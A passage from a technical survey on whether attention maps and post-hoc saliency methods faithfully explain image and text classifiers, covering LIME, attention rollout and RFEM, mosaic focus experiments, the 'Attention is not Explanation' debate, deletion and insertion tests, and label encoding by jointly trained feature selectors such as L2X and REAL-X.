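For LIME, which replaces a word with a placeholder instead of a gray patch, Lopardo and colleagues derive the approximation

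$$\beta_t \approx c\,(\alpha_t r_t - \alpha_t' r_t')$$

Here $\beta_t$ is LIME's weight for the word, $\alpha_t'$ and $r_t'$ are the attention weight and reading of the placeholder at the same position, and *c* is the same constant for every word. LIME therefore compares the word's contribution with the placeholder's. An important word can get a weight near zero if the placeholder contributes the same amount, so the choice of placeholder matters.

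The proof covers one layer of attention with no skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and no other nonlinear layers. The LIME result also assumes that every word is distinct and that the text is long but fills only a small part of the model's input window, so replacing a few words hardly affects the other attention weights. A picture fills its whole grid, so the approximation doesn't carry over directly to vision transformers. Lopardo and colleagues also tried a classifier with six layers. For one negative review, the correlation between LIME's weights and the average attention in the first layer was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of the weights. In this single document, attention seems to have tracked how strongly words mattered but not in which direction.

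The result is good evidence against explaining a decision with attention weights alone. It is weaker evidence for post-hoc explanation, because this model already computes the exact contributions $\alpha_t r_t$ when it makes a prediction. A one-layer INTR has the same structure, with salience in place of the reading, and could show users the products of salience and attention instead of the attention alone. The case for post-hoc methods is stronger in deeper networks, where no such simple sum is available. But Lopardo and colleagues say that no method has proved entirely satisfactory.

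### Correcting attention afterwards

Some researchers accept that raw attention is a poor explanation and try to improve it after training. A standard method for vision transformers, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the layers' attention tables together. This estimates how much of each patch reaches the class token. Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025), in *There is More to Attention*, argue that averaging drowns out the heads with strong signals. Their method, RFEM, multiplies the layers separately for each head *h* and keeps only unusually high values:

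$$a \ge \mu_h + K\sigma_h$$

Here *a* is a value in the head's combined attention table, $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ are the mean and standard deviation of that table's values, and *K* sets how strict the filter is. RFEM replaces the values that pass with 1 and the rest with 0, then adds up the filtered tables, giving more weight to heads with a higher maximum.

The filter removes noise, but it doesn't solve the problem that Lopardo and colleagues identified. With *K* = 1 and the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the example above, the threshold is 0.54, so only the sky passes, even though it contributes nothing.

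A second version, RFEM-Class, does better because it multiplies each attention weight $\alpha_t$ by the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to that weight before filtering. In the one-layer model, this gradient is $r_t$, so the product is the contribution $\alpha_t r_t$. The filter then receives 0, 0.6 and −0.1, and only the bill passes.

Ayyar and colleagues tested both versions on photographs of Mexican buildings, 284 of which came with recordings of where people looked. They also measured deletion, which tracks the class probability as pixels are removed, starting with the highest-ranked. A lower score is better, because the probability should fall quickly if the map is right.

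| Method | Correlation with human gaze | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| RFEM | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| AttnLRP | 0.42 | 0.32 |

AttnLRP, which traces the score back through every layer of the transformer, did better than RFEM-Class on a faithfulness test with ImageNet images (8.69 against 8.33) and on a deletion test with busier scenes. But RFEM-Class took about a third as long to compute.

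Agreement with human gaze measures only plausibility. People tend to look at the building, so if a network relied on the sky, a faithful map would score badly. The deletion scores are more relevant to faithfulness, but they are computed on pictures with missing pixels, so the doubts about unnatural inputs apply to them too.

### Choosing between maps that disagree

A user who computes several maps for the same prediction may get different answers. Lopardo and colleagues show this with one film review. Every method marked "questionable" as highly significant, but the attention weights ranked "popular" first. Only LIME and gradient times input identified words that counted against a positive rating.

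Part of the disagreement comes from the methods' definitions. Attention weights can't be negative, and a gradient measures the effect of a small change to the input, while LIME measures the effect of removing parts of it. Two maps can therefore differ without either being wrong. But users who want to know what decided the answer rarely have one of these definitions in mind, and they can't tell from the maps which to believe. Madsen and colleagues point out that a method's faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so a good result on one network doesn't show which method to use on another. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that no method of this kind can be faithful for every model.

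Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers who developed ProtoPNet, concluded in 2019 that people should use models that are interpretable from the start, especially when the stakes are high. As Madsen and colleagues summarize her argument, nobody can guarantee that an explanation of a black box is faithful, and relying on a false one can have serious consequences. On this view, the convenience of post-hoc methods doesn't make up for the risk that their explanations are wrong. Rudin also denies that interpretable models must be less accurate.

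The argument is strongest where nobody can check an explanation independently. But in drug discovery, researchers can test in the laboratory whether a highlighted part of a genetic sequence matters, so a map that is sometimes wrong can still be useful. A weakness of Rudin's alternative is that many "interpretable" networks constrain only some of their layers. ProtoPNet's prototypes, for example, sit on top of an ordinary convolutional network.

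*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for distrusting post-hoc methods. Standard training rewards only correct predictions. LIME and other removal methods also need the network to respond sensibly to missing input, and gradients can predict the effect of removing something only if the network responds roughly linearly, so that small changes predict large ones. A network may happen to have both properties, but standard training doesn't ensure either.

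The paper proposes two conditions for a faithful explanation. The explanation must predict, to within a stated tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input, and the altered input must be of a kind included in the model's training. For example, if a map attributes 2 points of the score to the lake and the tolerance is 0.5, removing the lake should lower the score by 1.5 to 2.5 points. This test is fair only if the network has learned to handle pictures with missing regions.

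This argument shows that standard training doesn't guarantee accurate maps from post-hoc methods, but it doesn't show that the maps are usually wrong. It also comes from a team presenting its own interpretable language model, and the experiments are on text. But the conditions apply equally to images and to built-in explanations. For example, a B-cos network's exact sum fails the prediction test if removing a region with a listed contribution of zero changes the score.

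### Changing the training but keeping the map

If standard training is the problem, one can change it and leave both the architecture and the explanation method alone. Shu (2025), in *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, does this using only image labels. For each training picture *x*, the method computes a gradient that shows which pixels most affect how strongly the predicted probabilities *p* concentrate on a few classes:

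$$R = \nabla_x\, \tfrac12 \lVert p(x)\rVert^2$$

It turns the areas with the strongest response into a soft mask *M*, then splits the gradient into a foreground part, $R\odot M$, and a background part, $R\odot(1-M)$. Two terms join the ordinary classification loss:

$$L = L_{class} + 1000\,e^{V} + 0.01\,e^{-D}$$

*V* measures how much the background gradient varies from pixel to pixel, and lowering it makes the network less sensitive to particular background details. *D* is high when pictures with similar foregrounds also have similar foreground gradients. After training, the user discards the mask and applies Grad-CAM or another post-hoc method as usual.

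Shu tested the method on five datasets with four networks. Accuracy was higher in all 20 combinations, by 0.30 to 2.52 percentage points. Some settings lacked repeated runs, so the smallest gains may be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to produce gains in all 20. With ResNet-50, the overlap between Grad-CAM's maps and the object rose by about one point on average over three datasets, while purely gradient-based maps hardly changed. Training took about 2.4 times as long and used about twice as much memory.

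The faithfulness tests gave mixed results. Insertion, the counterpart of deletion, reveals the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks how quickly the class probability rises. Insertion scores improved in all 12 combinations of network and dataset on birds, pets and dogs, but deletion scores got worse in 9. The new networks may have become better at recognizing incomplete pictures, which would raise the probability when few pixels are visible and keep it high for longer as pixels disappear, even if the maps were no more accurate. A control experiment on birds supports part of this explanation. The insertion score rose from 48.5 to 59.2 with the full method, and to 51.7 with a random mask unrelated to where the network was sensitive.

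The mask also depends on the network's own strongest responses, with no independent information about where the object is. If a network is most sensitive to the lake, the method may treat the lake as foreground and suppress the bird. On pet photographs, the mask kept 87% of the picture on average, which left little background to suppress, and deletion scores got worse for all seven kinds of map Shu tried with ResNet-50.

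## Whether the attended region is the one that decided the answer

On an ordinary photograph, nobody knows for certain which region determined a network's answer, so it is hard to tell a faithful attention map from one that merely looks right. One partial check is to measure how well the map matches the object's location. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) compared a captioning network's attention map for a word such as "dog" with the box that people had drawn around the dog. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for a perfect match) averaged 0.54, against 0.24 for 20 random locations out of 196. The attention tends to fall on the named object, but the network may still have chosen the word because of something else, such as a leash.

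Researchers designed a task in which only one part of the picture determines the label, so they know where the attention should fall.

### A mosaic with one relevant segment

Each picture in this task is a mosaic of nine segments. One segment belongs to one of the classes and determines the label. The other eight are drawn from a common pool of backgrounds, regardless of the label. In the version with photographs, the relevant segment shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight show objects from seven other categories. The training data contain the label of each mosaic but not the position of the relevant segment.

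A focus network *f* gives each segment $x_j$ a score, and softmax turns the nine scores into weights. The model averages the segments with these weights, and a classification network *g* assigns a class to the average:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{f(x_j)}}{\sum_i e^{f(x_i)}}, \qquad \tilde x = \sum_j \alpha_j x_j, \qquad \text{class probabilities} = \text{softmax}(g(\tilde x))$$

Pandey and colleagues count the focus as correct if the relevant segment gets the highest score. The focus network scores each segment separately, so no information can move between segments before the weights are applied. Large receptive fields therefore cannot explain attention to the wrong segment.

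### How an accurate classifier can focus on the wrong segment

In experiments with artificial data, where each segment is a pair of numbers, training produced models that were 100% accurate but focused correctly only about 70% of the time. Pandey and colleagues identify three causes of this gap.

The focus network can mistake a class for background. In the paper's example, a segment's focus score is the sum of its two numbers. The values below are invented but follow this rule. Every background segment is (0, 0), so its score is 0.

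| Class | Relevant segment | Its focus score | Its weight | Weight of each background segment | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 4 | 87% | 1.6% | (3.5, 0) |
| 2 | (1, −5) | −4 | 0.2% | 12.5% | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 3) | 4 | 87% | 1.6% | (0.9, 2.6) |

In a class 2 mosaic, the relevant segment gets the lowest weight of all nine, and the average is almost pure background. The classification network can still label every mosaic correctly if it assigns class 2 to any average near (0, 0). With three equally common classes, accuracy is then 100%, but the focus is correct in only 67% of mosaics. A focus network that used only the first number would give the relevant segment the highest score in every mosaic. But training rewards only correct labels, so it does not favor this solution over the other, which is equally accurate.

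The weights for class 2 correctly show what went into the average. But the answer would change if the one dark segment were replaced with a class 1 segment, and not if one of the eight highlighted segments were replaced with another background segment. A user who sees the highlighting would probably still conclude that the highlighted segments made the picture class 2.

The focus network can also be too simple for the task. In another example, no straight line separates the background from all three classes, so a linear focus network cannot always give the relevant segment the highest score. After training, the classification network compensated for these errors, and the model again reached 100% accuracy while it focused on the relevant segment about 67% of the time.

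Finally, a powerful classification network can make the focus network unnecessary. If all nine weights are equal, the relevant segment still makes up a ninth of the average, which may be enough to tell the classes apart. Once the classification network has learned to do this, it makes few mistakes for the focus network to learn from. In an example with six classes, the focus network gave background more weight than the relevant segment for three of them, although a simple correct rule existed.

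Pandey and colleagues noticed that when the answer was right but the focus was wrong, the weights were usually spread over several segments, as they are for class 2 in the table. A diffuse map may therefore be a useful warning that the focus is wrong. Training a network to produce sharper maps might also make them correct more often.

### Whether sharper weights are more often correct

Pandey and colleagues tested this on the photograph mosaics with four alternatives to ordinary softmax attention:

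- An entropy penalty adds a term to the training loss that is smallest when one segment holds all the weight.
- Sparsemax replaces softmax with a function that can set weights to exactly zero.
- Spherical softmax squares each score and divides it by the sum of the squares.
- Hard attention passes only the highest-weighted segment to the classification network once training is over.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct focus | Segments with more than 1% of the weight | Correct focus with deep features |
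|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 4.2 | 86.2% |
| Entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 3.5 | 83.6% |
| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 1.9 | 85.5% |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 2.6 | 91.3% |
| Hard attention | 92.1% | 87.6% | 1.3 | 86.5% |

Sparsemax improved correct focus by almost 12 points with no loss of accuracy. The entropy penalty also concentrated the weights on fewer segments but hardly changed correct focus, so concentrating the weights does not necessarily improve it.

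The last column, for models that average the focus network's deep features instead of the pictures, supports this conclusion. Sparsemax lost its advantage there and did slightly worse than softmax. Spherical softmax was correct most often, although it spread its weights over about as many segments as softmax (4.8 against 4.7).

The softmax model must have used segments with lower weights as well as its top one, unless the choice of top segment itself revealed the class. In at least 15% of mosaics, it gave the right answer while the highest weight was on an irrelevant segment. If it had used only the top segment, it would have had to guess whenever that segment was irrelevant. A third of those guesses would have been right, for an overall accuracy of at most 86.5%.

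Hard attention removes the other segments, and its accuracy is close to what this reasoning predicts. It focuses correctly in 87.6% of mosaics, and adding a third of the remaining 12.4% gives 91.8%, compared with the reported 92.1%. But training the classification network takes about nine times as much work with hard attention, because the network has to process every segment separately, and with deep features accuracy fell to 74.5%.

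Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that the mosaics are "cartoon-like". A real photograph may contain several regions that each determine the label on their own, and its background may correlate with the label. The task is still good evidence that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct map, because the map failed even under unusually favorable conditions.

### Replacing the attention weights

Most attention models lack one of those conditions, because their earlier layers mix information before the weights apply. A 2019 dispute over text classifiers shows how much this matters. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied a design common at the time, in which a recurrent network reads the text in both directions and computes one vector for each word. Attention then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer classifies the average.

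They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. A τ of 0.37 means the rankings agree on the order of about two thirds of word pairs, compared with half by chance. For comparison, they used a simpler network that computes each word's vector from that word alone.

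| Task | Recurrent network | Separate word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Type of anemia in hospital notes | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

Both networks use attention in the same way but compute the vectors it averages differently. The large gap therefore suggests that mixing is the main reason the recurrent network's weights are a poor guide to individual words. The simpler network classified texts about as well but was much worse at answering questions, so keeping words separate can reduce accuracy.

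Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients are not a ground truth about a model either. They also measured how much the prediction changed when they left out a word. This measure generally agreed with the gradients much better than attention agreed with either, so the low figures for attention are less likely to be just noise from the many irrelevant words in a text.

Their more controversial test asked whether different weights would have led to a different prediction. They kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times for each text. They also searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ that were as far as possible from the original weights $\alpha$ while leaving the prediction $\hat y$ almost unchanged:

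$$\text{maximize } \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

In one negative film review, the original attention was mostly on the word "waste", and the model gave a 1% probability that the review was positive. The probability was still 1% when the attention was moved to "was". Shuffling this review's attention weights typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of weights, from 0 if they are identical to 0.69 if they do not overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to 0.69.

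The one exception was that moving the attention usually did change the prediction when the model found diabetes in a hospital note, whether correctly or not. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words strongly indicate diabetes, so the model needs to attend to them.

Moving the weights might not matter for at least two reasons. First, if the recurrent network has already spread the negative judgment to every word's vector, any weighted average of these vectors will be negative. Second, when the model is confident, new weights could change the score a great deal and still count as equivalent under the test. A probability of 1% corresponds to a score of about −4.6 before conversion, and any score below about −3.9 keeps the probability below 2%.

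### Retraining the whole model

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. The component that computes the attention weights is trained together with the rest of the model, but Jain and Wallace replaced its output with weights that the model might never produce. They also searched separately for each text. An average film review has 179 words, so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one prediction, which makes its success unsurprising.

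Wiegreffe and Pinter add that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists. This is a fair objection, because many sets of weights can give the same score. If three regions would contribute 6, 4 and 1 points at full weight, then weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 5.1, but so do weights of 0.82, 0 and 0.18. If the model used the first set, that set still describes it correctly.

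They proposed a stricter test, which is to train a complete second model *a* that makes the same predictions as the original model *b* but attends to different words. Its loss is

$$L = D(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

*D* is the difference between the two models' predictions, and the KL term grows as their attention weights diverge. The constant λ sets how strongly training pushes the weights apart. The new weights now come from a single trained model that has to work for every text.

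They then used the weights of both models to guide a much simpler classifier, which processes each word without information from the others. If the weights mark informative words, this classifier should do well. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
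|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Same design with equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Retrained to attend elsewhere (λ = 0.001) | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple classifier with equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple classifier with the original model's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple classifier with the retrained model's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

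The second row is a useful check on any attention model. If equal weights work almost as well as learned ones, the attention can hardly explain the predictions. This was true of two sets of news texts, so Wiegreffe and Pinter left them out of their later tests. It was nearly true of the film sentences. On diabetes, learned attention made a clear difference and was also harder to replace, as the retrained model did worse than the original.

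On film reviews, both papers seem partly right. The retrained model was as accurate as the original, even though its attention was very different (a JSD of 0.615, where the maximum is 0.69). This supports Jain and Wallace, because it shows that a model can predict well without attending to particular words. But the simple classifier performed very well with the original weights, and worse with the new ones than with equal weights. The weights from ordinary training therefore contained real information about which words matter, as Wiegreffe and Pinter argue.

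In the last row, the retrained model's attention weights were of little use to a classifier that cannot combine information across words, but the recurrent network scored 0.905 with them. The vectors at the attended positions probably contained information from words elsewhere in the review. If so, the attention map misrepresents which words the model relied on. The architecture permits such a map, though ordinary training tends to produce a better one.

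However, the simple classifier shows only that the highlighted words are informative in general. The recurrent network may have relied on other words, so this result cannot establish that the original map is faithful.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The models' attention was quite similar on film sentences but varied considerably on notes that did not indicate diabetes, so part of the difference that Jain and Wallace found on those notes may be ordinary variation between training runs.

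Later work suggests that the result depends on the task and the training. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the retraining method on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but could not produce different attention. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) added a regularizing objective to training and found that, with this objective, moving the attention away from the original usually changed the predictions more. The main exception was the diabetes data.

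### Removing the most attended item

*Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019) used a more direct test, setting the highest attention weight in a trained classifier to zero and recording whether the decision changed. It did the same with a randomly chosen weight. If attention identifies what matters, removing the highest weight should often change the decision when removing the random one doesn't, and the reverse should almost never happen.

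The paper calls its overall results tentatively positive, but in many cases neither removal changed the decision, which was surprising because the models usually weighed ten or fewer sentences. One likely reason is redundancy, since a question about sports may contain several sentences that each give away the topic. Another may be mixing, because setting a weight to zero removes the vector at that position but not the information other positions have already taken from it. Lopardo and colleagues summarize the paper as concluding that attention is a noisy rather than reliable indicator of importance.

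Paul and colleagues argue that their image classifier INTR avoids this problem, because changing its attention weights would noticeably change the prediction. They are right that a one-layer version needs its attention to tell classes apart. With equal weights, it could only guess, because classes with identical attention maps get identical scores, whereas the text classifiers lost between 0.004 and 0.07 in F1. However, the attended locations may still contain information from elsewhere in the image.

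### Deletion and insertion tests

For images, researchers usually judge faithfulness by removing pixels instead of changing weights inside the network, so they can compare any two maps, whether built-in or post-hoc. A deletion test removes the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks the class probability. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and lower is better. An insertion test adds the pixels back in the same order to an empty or blurred image, so higher is better. The invented example below shows the deletion curves of two maps for the same prediction.

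| Share of the picture removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

Map A ranks the pixels better for this model. The test cannot show more than that, partly because the classifier may be reacting to the unnatural gaps in the picture, as with LIME.

These tests also use only how the map ranks the pixels. A map that gives three regions 50%, 30% and 20% of the weight gets the same score as one that gives them 34%, 33% and 33%, although the two would give a user very different impressions.

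Comparing scores across networks is even riskier. A network that fails as soon as a few pixels are missing will have a low deletion score for almost any map, while a robust network will have a high one. A fair comparison uses several maps from the same network, along with a map made without using the network.

Ayyar and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison for vision transformers. One of their measures deletes pixels from most to least important and in the reverse order, then takes the difference between the two results. A larger difference is better. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, a random map scored 0.02. A fixed bright spot in the middle of the picture scored 1.26, because photographers tend to put the object there. The weakest of the five existing methods scored 1.31, compared with 8.69 for AttnLRP, and it did worse than the fixed spot on two other datasets.

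The comparison also covers attention rollout. It is the closest of these methods to a built-in map, but the model does not use it to make the prediction. SAW and RFEM-Class both multiply the attention weights by gradients.

| Map | Insertion, buildings (higher is better) | Deletion, busy scenes (lower is better) | Insertion, busy scenes (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.848 | 0.324 | 0.517 |
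| SAW | 0.861 | 0.323 | 0.518 |
| RFEM-Class | 0.878 | 0.321 | 0.518 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.820 | 0.324 | 0.518 |
| AttnLRP | 0.552 | 0.312 | 0.515 |

The results don't favor post-hoc maps as a group. On photographs of buildings, attention rollout beat Grad-CAM on both insertion and deletion. On busy scenes, rollout and Grad-CAM were practically tied, and only AttnLRP stood out slightly on deletion. Insertion and deletion can also rank the methods differently. On the buildings, AttnLRP beat rollout on deletion but had by far the worst insertion score.

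Adding gradients to attention helped on the buildings, where SAW and RFEM-Class beat rollout on both tests. This agrees with the mathematical result that an attention weight alone leaves out what later layers do with the attended vector. But the differences are modest, and they almost disappear on busy scenes.

Djoumessi and colleagues (2025) tested the built-in evidence maps of their eye-disease classifier by removing the patches each map ranked highest and measuring how far the classifier's confidence fell. For diabetic eye disease, the maps from the sparse model with small receptive fields did best, and Grad-CAM on a standard vision transformer did worst. For macular degeneration, the sparse model with large receptive fields did better than the one with small fields, possibly because the lesions are larger.

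The maps belong to different networks, so the built-in maps may appear better only because the hybrid models were more sensitive to missing patches. The ranking also changed between diseases, which suggests that a small receptive field helps most when the evidence is small.

Djoumessi and colleagues also measured how many of the highlighted patches contained lesions that experts had marked. The sparse model with small receptive fields was clearly the most precise, but the test may have favored it because the patches were the same size as its receptive fields. Agreement with experts is also evidence that the map is medically useful, not that it is faithful to how the model decided.

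### Which properties make a map faithful

The best-supported way to make the attended region the one that decides the answer is to keep the regions' features separate until the attention map is applied. In the text experiments, attention agreed much better with gradients when each vector described a single word. For images, small receptive fields have a similar effect, and a hard mask on the input prevents the classifier from using anything from the removed regions. When receptive fields are large, projecting the map onto the image can mark the wrong place, as happened with ProtoTree's misplaced boxes.

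The mosaics show that keeping the segments separate does not ensure that the one with the highest weight decided the answer. No information moved between segments before the model applied the weights, yet the softmax model often gave its highest weight to an irrelevant segment. The problem was that the classification network received a mixture of all nine segments and could learn any interpretation of it that gave the right label. Computing the score from the map with a simple sum limits this freedom, provided that the user sees each region's contribution and not just its weight.

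An attention map is also more likely to explain the answer if the classifier performs worse without it. This is easy to test by retraining the model with every region given the same weight. If accuracy hardly changes, as with the news texts, the map is unlikely to explain much, however sensible it looks. A large drop shows that the model depends on the weights, but not whether the information came from the highlighted regions or had spread there from elsewhere.

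Entropy penalties, thresholds and sparse alternatives to softmax do not provide any of these properties by themselves. They make the map easier to read. Sparsemax and spherical softmax sometimes also improved the focus, but the results depended on the features being averaged. A designer using them for this purpose should measure correct focus on a task with a known answer, because a sharp map looks just as convincing when it highlights the wrong region.

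## Whether the choice of region can give away the answer

Label encoding is possible in designs such as iFAM because the selector processes the whole picture and is trained together with the predictor. The selector can therefore learn to classify the picture on its own and pass the result to the predictor through its choice of regions.

Suppose the task is to recognize handwritten digits from 0 to 9. The selector recognizes the digit and then uncovers a single pixel in the top row, the first for a 0, the second for a 1, and so on. These pixels are black in every picture, so their content has nothing to do with the digit. But the predictor can learn that a picture with only the seventh pixel uncovered is a 6. Accuracy is high and the mask is tiny, but the explanation is worthless. It is faithful to the predictor, which used only that pixel, but not to the classifier as a whole, which relied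 on the entire digit through the selector.

### Why joint training allows a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) found in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that a real system can behave almost exactly like this. They trained L2X on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and let it select one pixel per picture. It classified 96.0% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received the whole picture.

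The cause is the training objective. L2X and similar methods train the selector and the predictor together to maximize the average of

$$\log q_{pred}\big(y \mid m(x,s)\big) - \lambda R(s)$$

Here *s* is the mask, *m(x, s)* is the picture with the removed pixels replaced by a fixed value, and $q_{pred}$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label *y*. The penalty *R(s)* grows with the number of pixels kept, and λ sets its strength. L2X instead fixes the number of pixels kept in advance. The objective does not depend on whether the label reaches the predictor through the pixels' content or their position.

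The penalty even favors encoding the label in the mask. Suppose a mask that keeps 50 relevant pixels and a mask that encodes the label with one pixel both lead the predictor to give the correct label a probability of 95%. If the score is the natural log of that probability minus 0.01 for each pixel kept, the first mask scores −0.55 and the second −0.06. Jethani and colleagues prove that when the picture fully determines the label and there are no more classes than pixels, the best solution keeps at most one pixel.

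A code can also convey degrees of confidence. There are 307,721 masks that keep at most two of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture, and the predictor can assign different class probabilities to each.

### Features that switch the rule

Joint training can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting which patients with chest pain will die. A heart scan is the best guide if a patient's level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, is abnormal, but a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. The selector can use the troponin level to choose between the two images and then leave it out, because the predictor can infer the level from the image it receives. This lowers the penalty without changing accuracy, but a user who is shown the X-ray can't see that it was chosen because of a blood test.

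One test of this used artificial data with 11 numbers per example. The sign of the eleventh number determined which of the others affected the label, so the eleventh mattered in every example. The jointly trained methods selected it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, show that the problem is more general. They study switch features, which affect the outcome only through the range their value falls in. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate when the temperature is below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea when it is higher. If the selector always removes the temperature on warm days, the predictor can learn to treat a missing temperature as a code for "warm".

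They prove that joint training with a fixed fill-in value can leave out a switch feature at least as often as its most common range occurs, with no loss of accuracy. A feature that is positive half the time can therefore be left out in at least 50% of cases. The proof shows that such a solution exists and scores better than one whose selection doesn't give away the answer, but not that training will find it. In their experiments, though, L2X selected the switch feature in about 58% of cases, and INVASE, a similar method that can vary the number of features it selects, did so in about 51%, very close to the predicted rate.

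### A selector that decides first

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a version of this problem in text classification that is harder to notice. In its example, a review calls a film about Iran interesting but expresses disappointment at its length. Suppose "Iran" is correlated with negative reviews in the training data even more strongly than "disappointed" is. People who mark the important words in a review would avoid "Iran", so a selector trained to imitate them learns to classify the review as negative because of "Iran" but pass "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor then also classifies the review as negative.

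To the user, the classifier seems to have given one word too much weight, even though replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the answer. This explanation is misleading, but unlike the black pixel, the highlighted word is a believable reason for the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether the masks of existing text classifiers contain information about the decision. They trained a separate network to predict each classifier's decision from its mask, without the words. On film reviews, the network was right 69.1% of the time for one jointly trained classifier, compared with 50% by chance. On news articles with four possible topics, it was right 41.4% and 42.4% of the time for two jointly trained classifiers, compared with 25% by chance. For FRESH, which trains the selector and the predictor separately, the figures were lower, at 54.2% on reviews and 35.4% on news. Jacovi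 and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictors used the information.

Their solution is to reverse the order, so that the predictor first classifies the full text and the selector then finds a passage that leads the predictor to the same answer. The selector can no longer influence the decision, but the passage may leave out other things the predictor relied on. For images, this would give up the main advantage of a hard mask, which is that it keeps the background from the predictor.

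### Training the predictor on random masks

Jethani and colleagues propose a remedy, REAL-X, that still uses a selector before the prediction. The predictor trains on images with random masks that keep each pixel with probability one half. Because these masks are unrelated to the label, the predictor can't learn to infer the label from the mask and must use the visible content. The selector learns to choose masks that help this predictor, with a penalty for each pixel it keeps. Uncovering a black pixel in the top row no longer helps, because the predictor has never learned to associate its position with a digit.

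They use the same idea to test other methods. In their test, EVAL-X, they train an independent network on randomly masked pictures and then have it classify the pictures from the regions each method selected. The table shows the results on MNIST.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the independent network |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
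| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X uses the same optimization procedure as REAL-X but trains the two networks jointly, so the gap between them is good evidence that joint training is responsible. The exact figures are less certain, because a random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels. The independent network was therefore practically never trained on single-pixel masks, and its low accuracy for L2X may partly reflect the unfamiliar input. Jethani and colleagues checked the test against a separate model for each possible mask, but only on data with 11 features, where the scores differed by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

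The problem also appeared in chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. Here the methods selected blocks of pixels (super-pixels) instead of single pixels. L2X's accuracy was 75.0% with its own predictor and 54.0% with the independent network. About half of the X-rays showed the disease, so 54.0% is barely better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, compared with 2.29 for BASE-X, the next best method.

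Random masks do not prevent every kind of encoding. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) showed this in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, using pictures made of four patches. The left patches were blue or red, and the right patches showed cats or dogs. If the top-left patch was blue, the top-right animal determined the label, and if it was red, the bottom-right animal did. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the animal that determined the label and left out the color that made that animal relevant.

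Suppose both colors and both animals are equally common and independent of one another. If there is a dog at the top right, the label is "dog" with a probability of 75%, because "dog" is certain when the color is blue and 50% likely when it is red. A predictor trained on random masks learns this probability correctly and answers "dog". But the answer is right every time, because the selector has used the color to choose the patch.

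Puli and colleagues turn this discrepancy into a definition. A selection encodes the label if learning that the selector chose a region changes the probability of the label, even for someone who already knows what the region contains:

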